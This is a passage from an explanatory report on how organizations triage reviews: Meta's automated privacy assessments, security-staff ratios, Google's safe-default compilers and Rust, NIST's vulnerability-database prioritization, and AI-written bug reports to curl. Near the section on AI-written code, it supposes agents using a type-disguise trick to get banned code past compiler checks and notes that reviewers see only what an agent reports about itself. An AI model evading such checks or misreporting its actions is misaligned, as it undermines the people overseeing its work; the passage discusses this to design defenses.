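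NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, published in May 2025, is the most detailed account of the new process. NPR, the US public radio network, obtained internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which identifies the risks and lists requirements. The team must verify that it has met them before launch. The product team also decides whether to send the project to human reviewers, which it can do if the project involves new risks or if it wants more feedback. If Meta automated 90% of 1,800 reviews a month, people would review about 180.

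Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It told NPR that it audits the automated decisions on projects no person has assessed. But the documents showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions about products and user data in the EU were to stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

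In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organization. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100, while *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) says it was unspecified. Protti told staff in a memo that Meta needed fewer roles because it had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process. It is unclear how many reviewers Meta lost, since GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* lists program managers and shared services among the affected roles. The cuts make the redesign harder to reverse, because Meta would have fewer experienced people to take the work back if its audits found that the software was approving risky products.

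By March 2026, Meta was presenting AI as the core of the program. Protti writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that in most cases AI does "a first pass" while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact problems. The AI fills in parts of the intake forms, finds the relevant requirements and scans product proposals and code for problems. Protti says the goal is a culture in which manual processes are the fallback.

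### Where the accounts conflict

| | NPR's report, May 2025 | Protti's description, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | AI-driven decision based on a questionnaire | AI first pass "in most cases" |
| Human review | For new risks or at the product team's request | Experts double-check, and focus on novel and high-impact cases |
| Extent of automation | Up to 90% of assessments, with sensitive areas under consideration | No percentage |
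| Checks on the AI | Meta audits automated decisions | Experts conduct "ongoing oversight" |

The biggest uncertainty is what double-checking means. If an expert confirms every AI assessment before launch, a person still reviews every product, though with a risk of automation bias. If experts check only a sample, most products launch without human assessment. Meta's statement about auditing projects that humans don't assess suggests sampling, at least in 2025.

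The dispute about low-risk decisions is harder to resolve, because both sides could be right. Most product changes may be minor, so 90% of reviews could well be low-risk. Even in a sensitive area, a change can be minor, such as a new button color in an app for teenagers. But NPR understood the new system to cover critical updates to Meta's algorithms and changes to how people can share content, which are hard to call low-risk. Some of the plans in the documents were still under consideration, and Meta may not have carried them all out.

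Meta emphasizes that people make the rules for how it uses AI, but if software applies those rules without a person checking, it is still making part of the risk decision. For example, a person may have decided that any feature collecting precise location needs a clear notice, but someone or something still has to determine whether a particular feature collects precise location and whether its notice is clear.

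Meta could settle much of this by publishing how many projects a person examined before launch, broken down by subject and level of risk. It would also need to show how often the software was wrong, which it could measure by having experts review a random sample of automated approvals. They would work from the design and the code as well as the questionnaire, without seeing the AI's conclusions. If they found no serious mistakes in 300 approvals, Meta could be 95% confident that the rate of serious mistakes was below about 1%. With 1,620 automated decisions a month, that could still mean up to 16 serious mistakes monthly. If each review took a day, the sample would take a little more than one person-year, which Meta could easily afford.

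Meta's audits may already have measured the software's error rate, but no figure appears to be public. Meta hasn't published an error rate for its human reviewers either, so even if the software's rate were known, there would be no baseline to compare it with. Both would have been easiest to measure before the redesign, when Meta could have run the software silently alongside the human reviewers, as the Mayo Clinic did with its drug rules.

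### The team that wants to launch answers the questions

The people who built a product know the most about it, so self-declaration with escalation saves experts from having to reconstruct that knowledge. Security teams use questionnaires for the same reason. But the people answering want to launch the project, and their answers determine whether an expert ever sees it.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". According to NPR, Meta judges product teams partly by how quickly they launch. Meta says privacy is also a core part of its engineers' performance evaluations. Those evaluations may discourage careless answers, but a team benefits from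 a fast launch immediately, while a privacy problem may surface years later or never.

Suppose 90 of 1,800 projects in a month carry a serious risk, and the answers on the review forms reveal it in 72 of them. Software that interpreted every answer perfectly would still miss the other 18. An expert reading the same forms could miss them too, but an expert can become suspicious and ask a question that isn't on the form, and an instant decision leaves less room for that.

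A product team can also give a reviewer wrong answers in good faith. Facebook promised parents that children using its Messenger Kids app could talk only to contacts the parents had approved. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause*, coding errors let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents hadn't approved, and one error lasted from June 2018 to July 2019. The team could have honestly told a reviewer that parents approved every contact, and the reviewer would have had no reason to object to the design. Finding the problem would have required testing the app or reading the code closely.

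Meta's better safeguards therefore rely less on what the team reports. An automated step checks whether the mitigations agreed in a review are in the code, and a red team tries to get around the company's privacy controls as an outsider or a dishonest employee might. These checks work best on promises specific enough to test, such as deletion within a set number of days. They can't easily catch a risk that the team under review left off the form, because there is no agreed mitigation to look for.

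Letting AI fill in the form could reduce omissions. If the software reads the code and finds that a feature uses location data, the team can't forget to mention it. But tired or hurried teams may accept whatever the software has written, and any fact it overlooks will then be missing from the form on which the first pass depends. If the same model fills in the form and does the first pass, it could overlook the same fact twice. Meta hasn't published how it keeps the two steps independent. Reviewers who rely on an AI agent's description of its own actions face the same problem, because they see only what the agent reports.

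Facebook has had a larger version of this failure. Reuters' *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018) reports that the accounting firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls sufficiently effective for the period when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, gained access to users' personal data. PwC based its conclusion on the privacy program described in "Management's Assertion", according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. The FTC's 2020 order prohibits assessors from relying primarily on management's assertions, but it sets no similar limit on how far Meta's own reviews may rely on what a product team says.

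### Applying old decisions to new products

Meta's system depends on reusing decisions. The company has written hundreds of internal requirements that teams can apply to new products. When a product raises a question the requirements don't cover, senior experts decide it, and Meta turns their decision into a new requirement. Over time, fewer cases should need an expert.

Some of the benefits are plausible even without published figures. Two human reviewers may treat similar features differently, and neither can keep track of hundreds of data protection laws as they change. Software can apply the same requirement to every product and recheck old products when a law changes. It can also warn engineers while they are still writing the code, when a fix takes little work. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automation could reduce duplicated effort,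 though she said people still need to provide checks and balances.

When a rule is wrong, applying it consistently spreads the error to every product it covers, whereas a careless reviewer affects only the projects they review. The Shanghai eye hospital's software passed thousands of excessive nasal-spray doses for children because a single rule misread a number.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, makes a broader case against the redesign. In its analysis *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI reproduces the patterns in its training data, but a major purpose of a risk assessment is to find risks nobody has seen before. They also argue that a model trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to approve whatever Meta used to approve.

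The first argument is overstated. A language model can apply a general principle to an unfamiliar product and suggest ways people might misuse it. We don't know whether Meta's software does this well, but nothing about the technology rules it out. The argument about past approvals is stronger, because Meta has said it draws on past reviews. One of EPIC's examples is an internal policy that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. The example is poor evidence that people make better decisions than AI, but it supports the worry that software could learn a bad standard from people and apply it much more widely.

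A harder problem is recognizing that a case is new. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji describe how Meta's AI app published users' conversations with its chatbot on a public feed, and many users didn't realize it. Some had asked about medical symptoms or legal cases. Sharing to a feed is among the most familiar features of a social network, so a questionnaire about it might not reveal what was new here, the kind of thing people tell a chatbot. How Meta reviewed this feature isn't public, so we can't count it as a failure of the automated process, but an old decision could seem to fit a case like this and be badly wrong.

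Several current and former employees also expect the redesign to let more problems through. One former executive told NPR that launching more products with less scrutiny means "you're creating higher risks". Another thought it could be self-defeating, because outsiders scrutinize Meta's launches and regularly find problems that it should have taken more seriously. These people know the process well, but they were making predictions, and those who did the reviewing had a stake in keeping it. EPIC wants the law to require companies to publish their risk assessments. That would let outsiders test the predictions, though companies might be less candid in assessments the public would read.

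### The regulator's response

No regulator appears to have responded publicly to the redesign. The FTC and Meta were already in dispute over the earlier process, which relied mainly on people. The independent assessor's first report, covering October 2020 to April 2021, found that the foundations of an effective program were in place but that substantial work remained. The FTC then proposed to bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program had no material gaps. Meta (2024) responded that it had complied with the order and that the FTC was mistaking gaps in the program for ineffectiveness.

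Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because the FTC blacked out the findings on privacy review in the public version of its proposal. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes similar gaps in the assessor's published report. Meta also disputes the agency's authority to change the order. In November 2026, Meta's lawyer was still arguing that only a federal court has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

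The order still provides for an independent check on the new process. An assessor must evaluate the program every two years and separately judge the new version of any safeguard Meta changes during that period. Counting forward from the first report, the current period runs from about April 2025 to April 2027, so it covers almost the whole redesign. The assessor would have to finish within 60 days of the period's end, by about June 2027.

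## Security engineers outnumbered by developers

Meta does not publish how many privacy reviewers it has, but consultants have counted the software security staff at large companies since 2008. The often-quoted figure of one security engineer for every hundred developers comes from their surveys. A recent edition seems to give one for every 24, but it includes many people whose main job isn't security. At either ratio, security engineers can read only a small part of developers' code, so companies have looked for ways to choose what the engineers read or to reduce how much needs reading.

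### Where one in a hundred comes from

The surveys are part of the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which records the security practices of participating companies. Each must have a software security group, a central team responsible for software security. Assessors interview about 20 people per company to determine which practices it follows, according to *Exploring the Shift*, a study of BSIMM data.

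The figure dates from the first survey, of nine companies. Migues (2009), in the mailing-list post *Positive impact of an SSG*, put the average at "a little under 100:1", counting testers as well as developers. When the survey had grown to 30 companies, McGraw, Chess and colleagues, in *Software [In]security*, still found an average of just over 1%, or one security group member for every 100 developers. For the 78 companies in the sixth edition, McGraw (2016), in *Four Software Security Findings*, gives an average of one per 75 developers and a range from one per six (16.7%) to about one per 3,300 (0.03%). McGraw also gives the average as 1.51%, which is closer to one per 66.

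The average for the sixth edition gives every company equal weight, so a firm with two security engineers and 40 developers counts as much as a bank with 30,000 developers. Dividing all the developers by all the security staff gives many more developers per security staff member. The table shows this ratio for four editions, calculated from average team sizes for the first two. It also shows the effect of adding security champions, who are developers, testers and others with some responsibility for security alongside their main job. The figures for the first survey come from a presentation by Cigital (2009), the consultancy that helped create BSIMM, and those for the fourteenth come from Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023).

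| Edition | Companies | Developers per security group member | Developers per group member or champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 189 | 65 |
| Second | 30 | 231 | 82 |
| Sixth | 78 | 265 | 90 |
| Fourteenth | 130 | 75 | 24 |

Synopsys' *BSIMM15* (2025) reports 11,100 security professionals for 270,000 developers, or one per 24. The fourteenth edition has the same totals and divides the security professionals into about 3,600 members of security groups and 7,500 champions. Without the champions, the ratio is one per 75. The number of companies fell from 130 to 121 between the two editions, so the publisher may have carried the totals over.

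The fourteenth edition's figure of one group member per 75 developers is calculated from the combined headcount of all the companies, while McGraw's earlier average is the mean of the companies' individual ratios, so the two match only by coincidence. The combined figure was one per 265 in the sixth edition. The participating companies changed between the two editions, so the difference may not mean that companies improved their staffing.

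The newest edition, BSIMM16, covers 111 organizations with 223,700 developers and about 91,200 applications. The announcement by Black Duck (2026) doesn't give the number of security staff, so the ratio can't be updated from it.

These figures only approximate the number of developers per reviewer. If champions spent a tenth of their time on security, the 7,500 in the fourteenth edition would add the equivalent of 750 full-time staff, and the ratio would be one per 62 developers. Security groups also write policy, train developers and respond to attacks. If a third of their members reviewed software full time, there would be one reviewer per 225 developers. The surveys also leave out companies with no security staff, because a company needs a security group to take part.

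BSIMM's figure of one in a hundred describes what companies do, though people sometimes mistake it for a recommendation. BSIMM doesn't measure whether a company with that ratio finds more of its flaws than one with half as many security engineers.

### Questionnaires that choose the projects

The 3,600 group members in the fourteenth edition were responsible for about 97,000 applications, or 27 each. If a thorough design review took two weeks, a group member who did nothing else would need about a year to review all 27 once. Many companies therefore rank their applications by risk, scoring each one on the development team's answers to questions such as whether it is open to the internet and what data it holds. Security engineers examine the applications with the highest scores, and the others may get only automated scans.

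McGraw found that using a questionnaire to rank applications was one of nine practices that appeared among the 11 companies with the highest BSIMM scores but not among the 11 with the lowest. The practice also becomes more common as companies gain experience. Of 49 companies in the fourteenth edition that had been assessed twice, 23 ranked their applications at the first assessment and 28 at the second.

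This is weak evidence that questionnaires direct experts to the right projects. The top companies had far more developers than the bottom ones and had run security programs for an average of 6.8 years, compared with 1.25. Also, the BSIMM score counts the practices a company has adopted, including ranking applications. Auditing a random sample of the low-scoring applications would be a better test.

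A questionnaire has the same weakness as self-declaration at Meta, because the experts may never look at a project whose team gives a wrong answer. It also describes an application at only one moment, and a tool for booking meeting rooms may deserve its low score only until somebody connects it to the staff directory. Some flaws also don't depend on how sensitive the application seems, since a single careless line of code can let an attacker take over a user's account.

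### Developers as part-time reviewers

A security group can increase the number of reviewers by training a developer in each team as a security champion. The champion answers colleagues' questions, looks at risky changes and passes hard cases to the security group. Champions already know their team's code, whereas a security engineer from outside the team might need days to understand it.

The most experienced companies rely heavily on champions. McGraw's top 11 companies had an average of 29 security group members for 10,000 developers, or one per 345. The bottom 11 had one per 176, so they were better staffed by the usual measure, but they had no champions. The top companies had 118 on average, which gave them one person for every 68 developers when champions are included.

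In the fourteenth edition, 80 of the 130 companies had champions. Black Duck reports that 88% of the highest-scoring companies had them, compared with 38% of the lowest-scoring, although the same report elsewhere gives the second figure as 20%. Black Duck says it can't tell whether champions raise a company's score or whether older programs simply have both champions and higher scores. Some of the practices counted in the score also involve champions directly, which accounts for part of the link.

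BSIMM doesn't measure how many flaws champions catch. Champions know less about security than full-time specialists, and they work to the same deadlines as the colleagues whose code they check. They also need time for the work. For *Software security is your highest priority. Do your developers know that?*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) surveyed programmers around the world and found gaps in secure practice, culture and training. They warn that an organization may claim to prioritize secure development without supporting it. A champion at such an organization may get no time for the role.

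### How Google made one kind of flaw hard to write

Questionnaires and champions help find more of the flaws in code, but they don't reduce how many are introduced. Google's security engineers concluded that finding flaws after the code is written would never be enough. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, an account of their work, argues that experts who have to understand hundreds of thousands of lines of code will probably miss something, and that their assessment covers only the version they read. The engineers turned to safe defaults instead, starting with some of the most common flaws on the web.

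Suppose a website's search page takes the search term from the web address and displays it after the words "You are searching for". An attacker can write a link to the page with program code in place of the search term. If the page inserts the term without cleaning it, the browser of anyone who follows the link will run the code as though it came from the website, and the code can then read that person's private data. Security engineers call this cross-site scripting.

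The traditional defense is to teach developers to clean any text that might come from outside. But a large web application can have hundreds of places where text could run as code, and missing one is enough to leave the application vulnerable. The text may also have passed through several servers and a database, so a developer can't easily tell whether somebody has already cleaned it.

*If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (Wang, Bangert and Kern) describes how Google removed this burden. Engineers went through the web's technical standards and listed the functions that can turn text into running code. They changed the compiler, the program that checks and translates developers' code before release, so that it rejects any new code that uses those functions. Developers instead use safe replacements, which accept only values of special types. For example, the replacement that adds content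 to a page takes a SafeHtml value and does not accept ordinary text.

A developer can create a SafeHtml value by writing the text in the program itself, where an attacker can't change it, by passing the text through a function that strips out anything dangerous, or by using a template that does this automatically. If none of these will work, the developer can ask a security expert to approve an exemption. The expert first checks whether a safe function could do the job after all, then whether the code is written in a way that lets a reviewer be confident it is secure.

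The compiler checks only that the value has the right type, not whether a particular piece of text is dangerous, so the check is quick enough to run on every build. Developers see the error while they are still working on the code, usually with a suggested fix. Google uses the same method for database queries, to stop attackers from inserting commands through a search box.

### Ten thousand changes and eight reviews

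Google's developers submitted about 10,000 changes involving JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, each week. Between October 2018 and February 2019, the security team received an average of fewer than eight exemption requests a week. Later, according to Wang and colleagues, the share of JavaScript changes that went to a security reviewer stayed below 0.1%.

If security experts spent 15 minutes on each of the 10,000 changes, the review would take 2,500 hours a week, which is full-time work for more than 60 people. With a tool that doubled their reading speed, it would still take more than 30. Eight exemption requests, at an hour each, take one person one day. Safe defaults reduce the workload this much because experts no longer need to read most of the changes.

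They also differ from the triage rules that hospitals use to exempt routine drug orders from review. Exempting an order doesn't change how likely it is to contain an error, so the hospital relies on errors being rare or minor. When the compiler accepts a change, it has checked the property that the expert would have looked for. Experts can then read almost none of the changes without a matching rise in missed flaws of that kind.

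Wang and colleagues followed one of Google's most actively developed web applications, which had ten reported flaws of this type in the year before it adopted the method, two during the year of adoption and one in the year after. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, the probability of a drop from ten to one would be about 0.6%. But the team was one of the first to volunteer for strict secure coding, so it may have been more careful in other ways too.

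The company-wide data point in the same direction. Cross-site scripting made up a shrinking share of the serious flaws that outside researchers reported to Google, and a growing share of the remaining cases came from old code the compiler had exempted. The new compiler rules would cause that shift towards old code, but a general improvement in security would not obviously do so. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* reports that a large application such as Gmail used to have tens of these flaws a year, while all the applications built on Google's safe frameworks together now have a low single-digit number. These figures cover only flaws that somebody found, but Google pays outsiders to look for them, so they are better evidence than the voluntary error reports in hospital pharmacies.

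### Memory-safe code in Android

Google has done something similar with Android. Much of Android is written in C and C++, languages in which programmers have to manage memory themselves. Mistakes such as writing past the end of the space set aside for an image, or using a piece of memory after releasing it, can let attackers take control of a phone. The programming language Rust has rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory and for how long, and its compiler rejects most code that breaks them.

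Google left most of the old code alone and wrote more of the new code in Rust. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's own developers added slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, after allowing for deletions. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities that year for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%.

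The number of memory flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the drop in their share isn't only due to other flaws becoming more common. Android still has many of those other flaws. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a single month's fixes.

Vander Stoep also compares flaws per line. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its older C and C++ code. A count of one could easily be luck, but even if the true number were five, Rust would still have about a thousandth as many per line. The comparison is somewhat unfair to C and C++, because researchers have had many more years to find the flaws in that code, but the Rust code would need about 5,000 flaws to match the older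 code's rate.

| Rust compared with C++ in Android, 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|
| Changes that Google had to withdraw (medium and large changes) | About a quarter as many |
| Revisions before approval, for changes of similar size | About 20% fewer |
| Time in code review | About 25% less |

The code review in this table is the ordinary check by a colleague that Google requires for every change. Google compared changes of similar size, and many of the same developers wrote in both languages. But developers choose where to use Rust, and a new component is usually easier to change safely than an old one with many hidden dependencies, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work rather than the language. Even if Rust accounts for all of it, a 25% saving in reading time is small compared with the benefit of not having to check most of the code for memory errors.

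Reviewers still have to read the code in blocks marked "unsafe", where developers can do things that the compiler can't fully check, such as controlling hardware directly. These blocks contain about 4% of Android's Rust code, or around 200,000 of five million lines. The one potential vulnerability was in unsafe code that handled images. Google fixed it before release, and Android's memory manager would have stopped attackers from exploiting it anyway, by crashing the program when it wrote outside its space. The crash reports didn't make clear what had happened, which slowed the response.

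### The cost, and the flaws that remain

Google describes the ongoing work as modest, with a small team supporting many thousands of web developers, but doesn't report the total staff time needed to reach that point. The single web application had a few tens of engineers working on its user interface, and its team took about a year to clean up most of the old code. Across the company, Google automatically exempted existing code so that it would still compile, then reduced the exemptions over several years. By the end of 2020, the exemptions covered less than 1% of more than a million JavaScript files.

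Google also had advantages that many companies lack. Its developers keep their code in one shared repository, build it with the same tools and can't add a change without a review, so one modification to the compiler reached everyone. A company whose teams each choose their own tools would have to repeat the work for each team, although it could start from the parts of the system that Google has published.

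Concentrating safety in a few components means that a flaw in one of them, such as the function that strips dangerous code from text, affects every application that uses it. But these components change rarely, so experts have time to examine them line by line.

Compilers can't catch other flaws because detecting them requires knowing what the developer should have written. Suppose a hospital's application lets any logged-in doctor read any patient's record. The code can be free of type and memory errors and still give thousands of people access to records they have no reason to see. This is an authorization error. A shared framework can ensure that every request goes through a permission check, but *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* notes that the policy details usually depend on the application. Logic errors are similar. A shop that accepts an order for minus three televisions may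 end up paying the customer, and only someone who knows how shops work would recognize the mistake.

Safe defaults give security engineers more time for such cases, but don't show which applications have one. A company still needs a questionnaire, a champion or some other way to choose which applications they should review.

### When AI writes the code

If a company's developers increased their output eightfold with AI, as Anthropic's engineers did, its security engineers and champions would have far more code to check. If the developers mainly changed existing applications, the number of applications would stay about the same, so a risk questionnaire would hold up better, but its answers would go out of date faster.

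In the latest BSIMM survey, Black Duck, which sells security products, reports a 12% increase in companies' use of risk ranking to decide where code from language models is safe to deploy. It also reports a 10% increase in their use of custom rules that help automated review tools catch problems specific to AI-written code. These figures don't establish whether AI-written code has more flaws than human code, or how many of the flaws the tools catch.

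Of the three approaches, safe defaults are the least affected by the volume of changes. The compiler applies the same rules no matter who wrote the code, and an AI agent can act on the error message immediately. If Google's 10,000 weekly changes grew to 80,000 and developers asked for exemptions at the same rate, the security team would get about 64 requests a week, which two people could still handle.

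That estimate assumes that agents don't look for ways around the rules. Wang and colleagues show how a developer can disguise a value's type in two lines and get banned code past the compiler. They consider this a negligible concern at Google because such code looks odd and a colleague would notice it in review. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* likewise assumes that nobody deliberately undermines the safety rules in code that one person writes and another reviews. An agent trying to get a program to compile might use the disguise simply because it works, and a developer who gets eight times as much code to review may not notice. A company could add the disguise to the list of things that need an expert's approval, but its experts would then get more requests.

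Agents also run commands, and Google has safe defaults for commands too. For some of its live systems, engineers send commands through an intermediary program, which can check that an action is safe, require a second person's approval or limit how fast anyone can do something destructive. Agents' commands could go through the same program. It would have to detect dangerous commands, which is harder than checking a type, but it would not rely on the agent's description of its actions.

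AI reviewers would add the most by finding errors the compiler can't catch, such as authorization errors. A reviewer needs to know a hospital's policy to recognize that a doctor shouldn't be able to open a particular record. If the staff know the policy but haven't written it down, an AI reviewer has to infer it from the code, and may assume that the hospital intended whatever the code allows. A reviewer based on the same model as the agent that wrote the code could also make the same mistake about the policy.

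Before relying on an AI reviewer, a company could plant 100 known authorization errors in realistic changes, some written by people and some by different models, and count how many errors the reviewer finds and how many harmless changes it flags. If it found 80, its true detection rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 71% and 87%. Comparing the results by author would show whether the reviewer missed more errors in code from its own model, but the test would need several hundred planted errors unless the difference was large.

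## The US vulnerability database stops analyzing every report

When a flaw is found in released software, everyone who runs the software needs to know whether it affects them and how urgently to fix it. Analysts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tried to answer those questions for every publicly listed flaw until April 2026, when NIST announced which flaws they would no longer routinely examine. This triage design is called dropping the tail.

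### What the analysts add

A reported flaw first gets a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, an international catalog sponsored by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST copies the entry into its National Vulnerability Database, usually within an hour. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, an analyst then reads the public material about the flaw, classifies its type, scores its severity if nobody else has, and lists the affected products and versions in a format that software can read. A second analyst checks the work.

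The product list lets organizations automate much of their own checking. A hospital may run thousands of programs, and its scanning software can compare them with the lists in the database. If a flaw has no list, a scanner that depends on the database may miss it, even if the hospital runs the faulty program. About 300,000 users visited the database in the 30 days before April 7, 2026, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

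### How the analysts fell behind

NIST (2026) attributes its change of policy to growth in submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, they were almost a third higher than a year earlier. Analysts completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the database received reports of 48,171 new flaws that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

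The inspector general puts much of the blame on management. The analysts are contractors, and in February 2024 their contract lapsed, which almost stopped the work. NIST did not have a fully trained team again until November, and it also gave analysts other tasks, such as answering emails. The backlog grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

NIST's announcement doesn't include the number of analysts, so their output is a better guide to capacity. They have never finished analyzing more than 5,000 flaws in a month. The inspector general estimated that they could have finished about 5,300 a month in 2024 if all of them had been trained and working only on the database. That would be about 64,000 a year, more than arrived in 2025, so a better-run program might have kept up through that year. It could not have kept up in 2026, when disclosures had passed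 100,000 by November 18, or about 9,400 a month (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

### The rule of April 15, 2026

NIST still lists every flaw, but its analysts now give priority to three categories:

- flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which attackers are already using
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", which a 2021 executive order defines by what the software can do, such as run with elevated privileges or control access to data

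NIST aims to analyze each flaw in the catalog within one business day of its being added. It labels everything outside the three categories "Not Scheduled", though the announcement now uses the wording "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". It also moved the backlog of flaws published before March 1, 2026 into that group, and may return to them as resources allow. Anyone can email NIST to request an analysis, but the agency doesn't promise a deadline.

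Analysts also stopped routinely scoring flaws that already had a severity score from whoever submitted them. The inspector general had tested how repeatable such scores are and found that its own evaluators agreed only 12% of the time. NIST replied that its analysts train for months and double-check every score, so they may do better. Still, if scores vary this much between scorers, adding a second one is a poor use of analysts' limited time.

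NIST acknowledges that the categories may miss important flaws, and the requests are meant to catch them. But users have to know that a flaw matters to them before they can ask for an analysis, and those who rely on a scanner may need the missing product list to find that out. Requests are therefore most likely to come from people who already follow the flaw closely.

### Waiting for the first attack

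For the known-exploited category, the database relies on CISA, which adds a flaw to its catalog after confirming that attackers are using it. By then, someone has usually been harmed. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describes four flaws that CISA added on November 20, 2026. Attackers had already used one of them, in a Cisco product, to break into a Russian organization. Another, in an SAP product, had an identifier from 2025 and a middling severity score of 6.5 out of 10, so analysts working in order of severity would have put it behind many others.

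The signal is valuable because it picks out so few flaws. Between February 2024 and December 2025, CISA added only 226 that NIST had not already analyzed, or about ten a month. Even so, NIST took longer than one weekday to analyze 34% of them. Speed matters because deadlines can be short. Federal agencies had until Monday, November 23, to deal with the four flaws CISA added on Friday, November 20, so an analysis that met NIST's target could have arrived on the day of the deadline.

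Waiting for an attack makes some sense for software flaws, since most users can still install a fix after the first victim is hit, but it would make much less sense for an AI agent's irreversible actions. The other two categories select flaws by the kind of software, whether or not anyone has exploited them, so a dangerous flaw in a program outside those categories may get no analysis until attackers exploit it.

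### Who fills the gap

At their 2025 pace, the analysts would have completed about 37,000 entries by the time disclosures passed 100,000, or a little over a third. The real share of new flaws that were analyzed may be lower. The Hacker News (2026) cites an estimate by VulnCheck, a security company, that NIST had analyzed about 14,000 of the flaws numbered in 2025, or 32%. NIST's higher figure of 42,000 counts work done during the year, which probably included many older flaws and may have included repeat analyses. VulnCheck's estimate leaves about 30,000 flaws from 2025 unanalyzed, which is close to the size of the backlog.

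The new labels can also lead a manager who watches only the queue to conclude that NIST has caught up. Jericho (2026), in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*, followed the database's public dashboard after the change and found only trivial numbers of flaws awaiting or undergoing analysis. The unanalyzed flaws were now listed under "Not Scheduled".

Other organizations do some of the analysis that NIST skips. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organizations that submit flaws included a severity score, and CISA scores flaws that arrive without one. A software company may know things about its own product that NIST can't learn from public sources, but it also has a reason to make the flaw look minor. VulnCheck found that about 10,000 flaws from 2025 still had no score in April 2026. Lists of affected products are harder to replace because writing them is slow manual work.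 ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) proposes that CISA lead on urgent flaws while NIST supplies the product data for them.

Users can also buy the analysis or do it themselves, and the inspector general warned that both raise costs and the chance of missing a critical flaw. Nobody appears to have measured how often that has happened under the new rule. One test would be to count the flaws that were "Not Scheduled" when CISA added them to its catalog. Each would be a flaw that attackers exploited but that fell outside the other two categories. The count would be a minimum because it would leave out attacks that CISA never learned about.

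### Cheap reports and a small team of maintainers

AI tools add to the load at the stage where people find and report flaws. The best public account comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that is used in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time and estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. In September 2025 the project had a seven-person security team and received three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Assessing a report took from a few hours to several days and usually involved several people.

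Many of the early AI-written reports were fabricated, and some described crashes in functions that did not exist. Stenberg tried requiring reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN, a free-software news site. Reporters he banned could open a new account the next day. In January 2026, curl ended its bug bounty, which paid for reports of real flaws.

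Fabricated reports then became rare, but the workload grew. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that fabricated reports have been practically gone since spring, and that all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months involved AI. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) writes that by May the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Accurate reports take longer to handle than fabricated ones because the team has to work out whether a real bug is also a security risk, and then fix it.

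*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes figures from the security company Contrast Security that show how much more it can cost to review findings than to produce them. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take about 1,780 hours, roughly a year's work for one engineer, and cost $128,000. The price of producing a report used to limit how many a project received, but that limit has largely gone.

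### A month without reports

In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports altogether. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested and caught up on other work, no emergency came up, and no worried company bought a support contract. He also said it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited.

On September 15, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours, rated it high severity and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The flaw had presumably been there throughout July, and if the researcher had found it at the start of that month, the report would have waited until August. A pause does little harm in most months because serious flaws are rare, but one uneventful pause is weak evidence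 that the next would be as safe.

### Handling minor flaws in public

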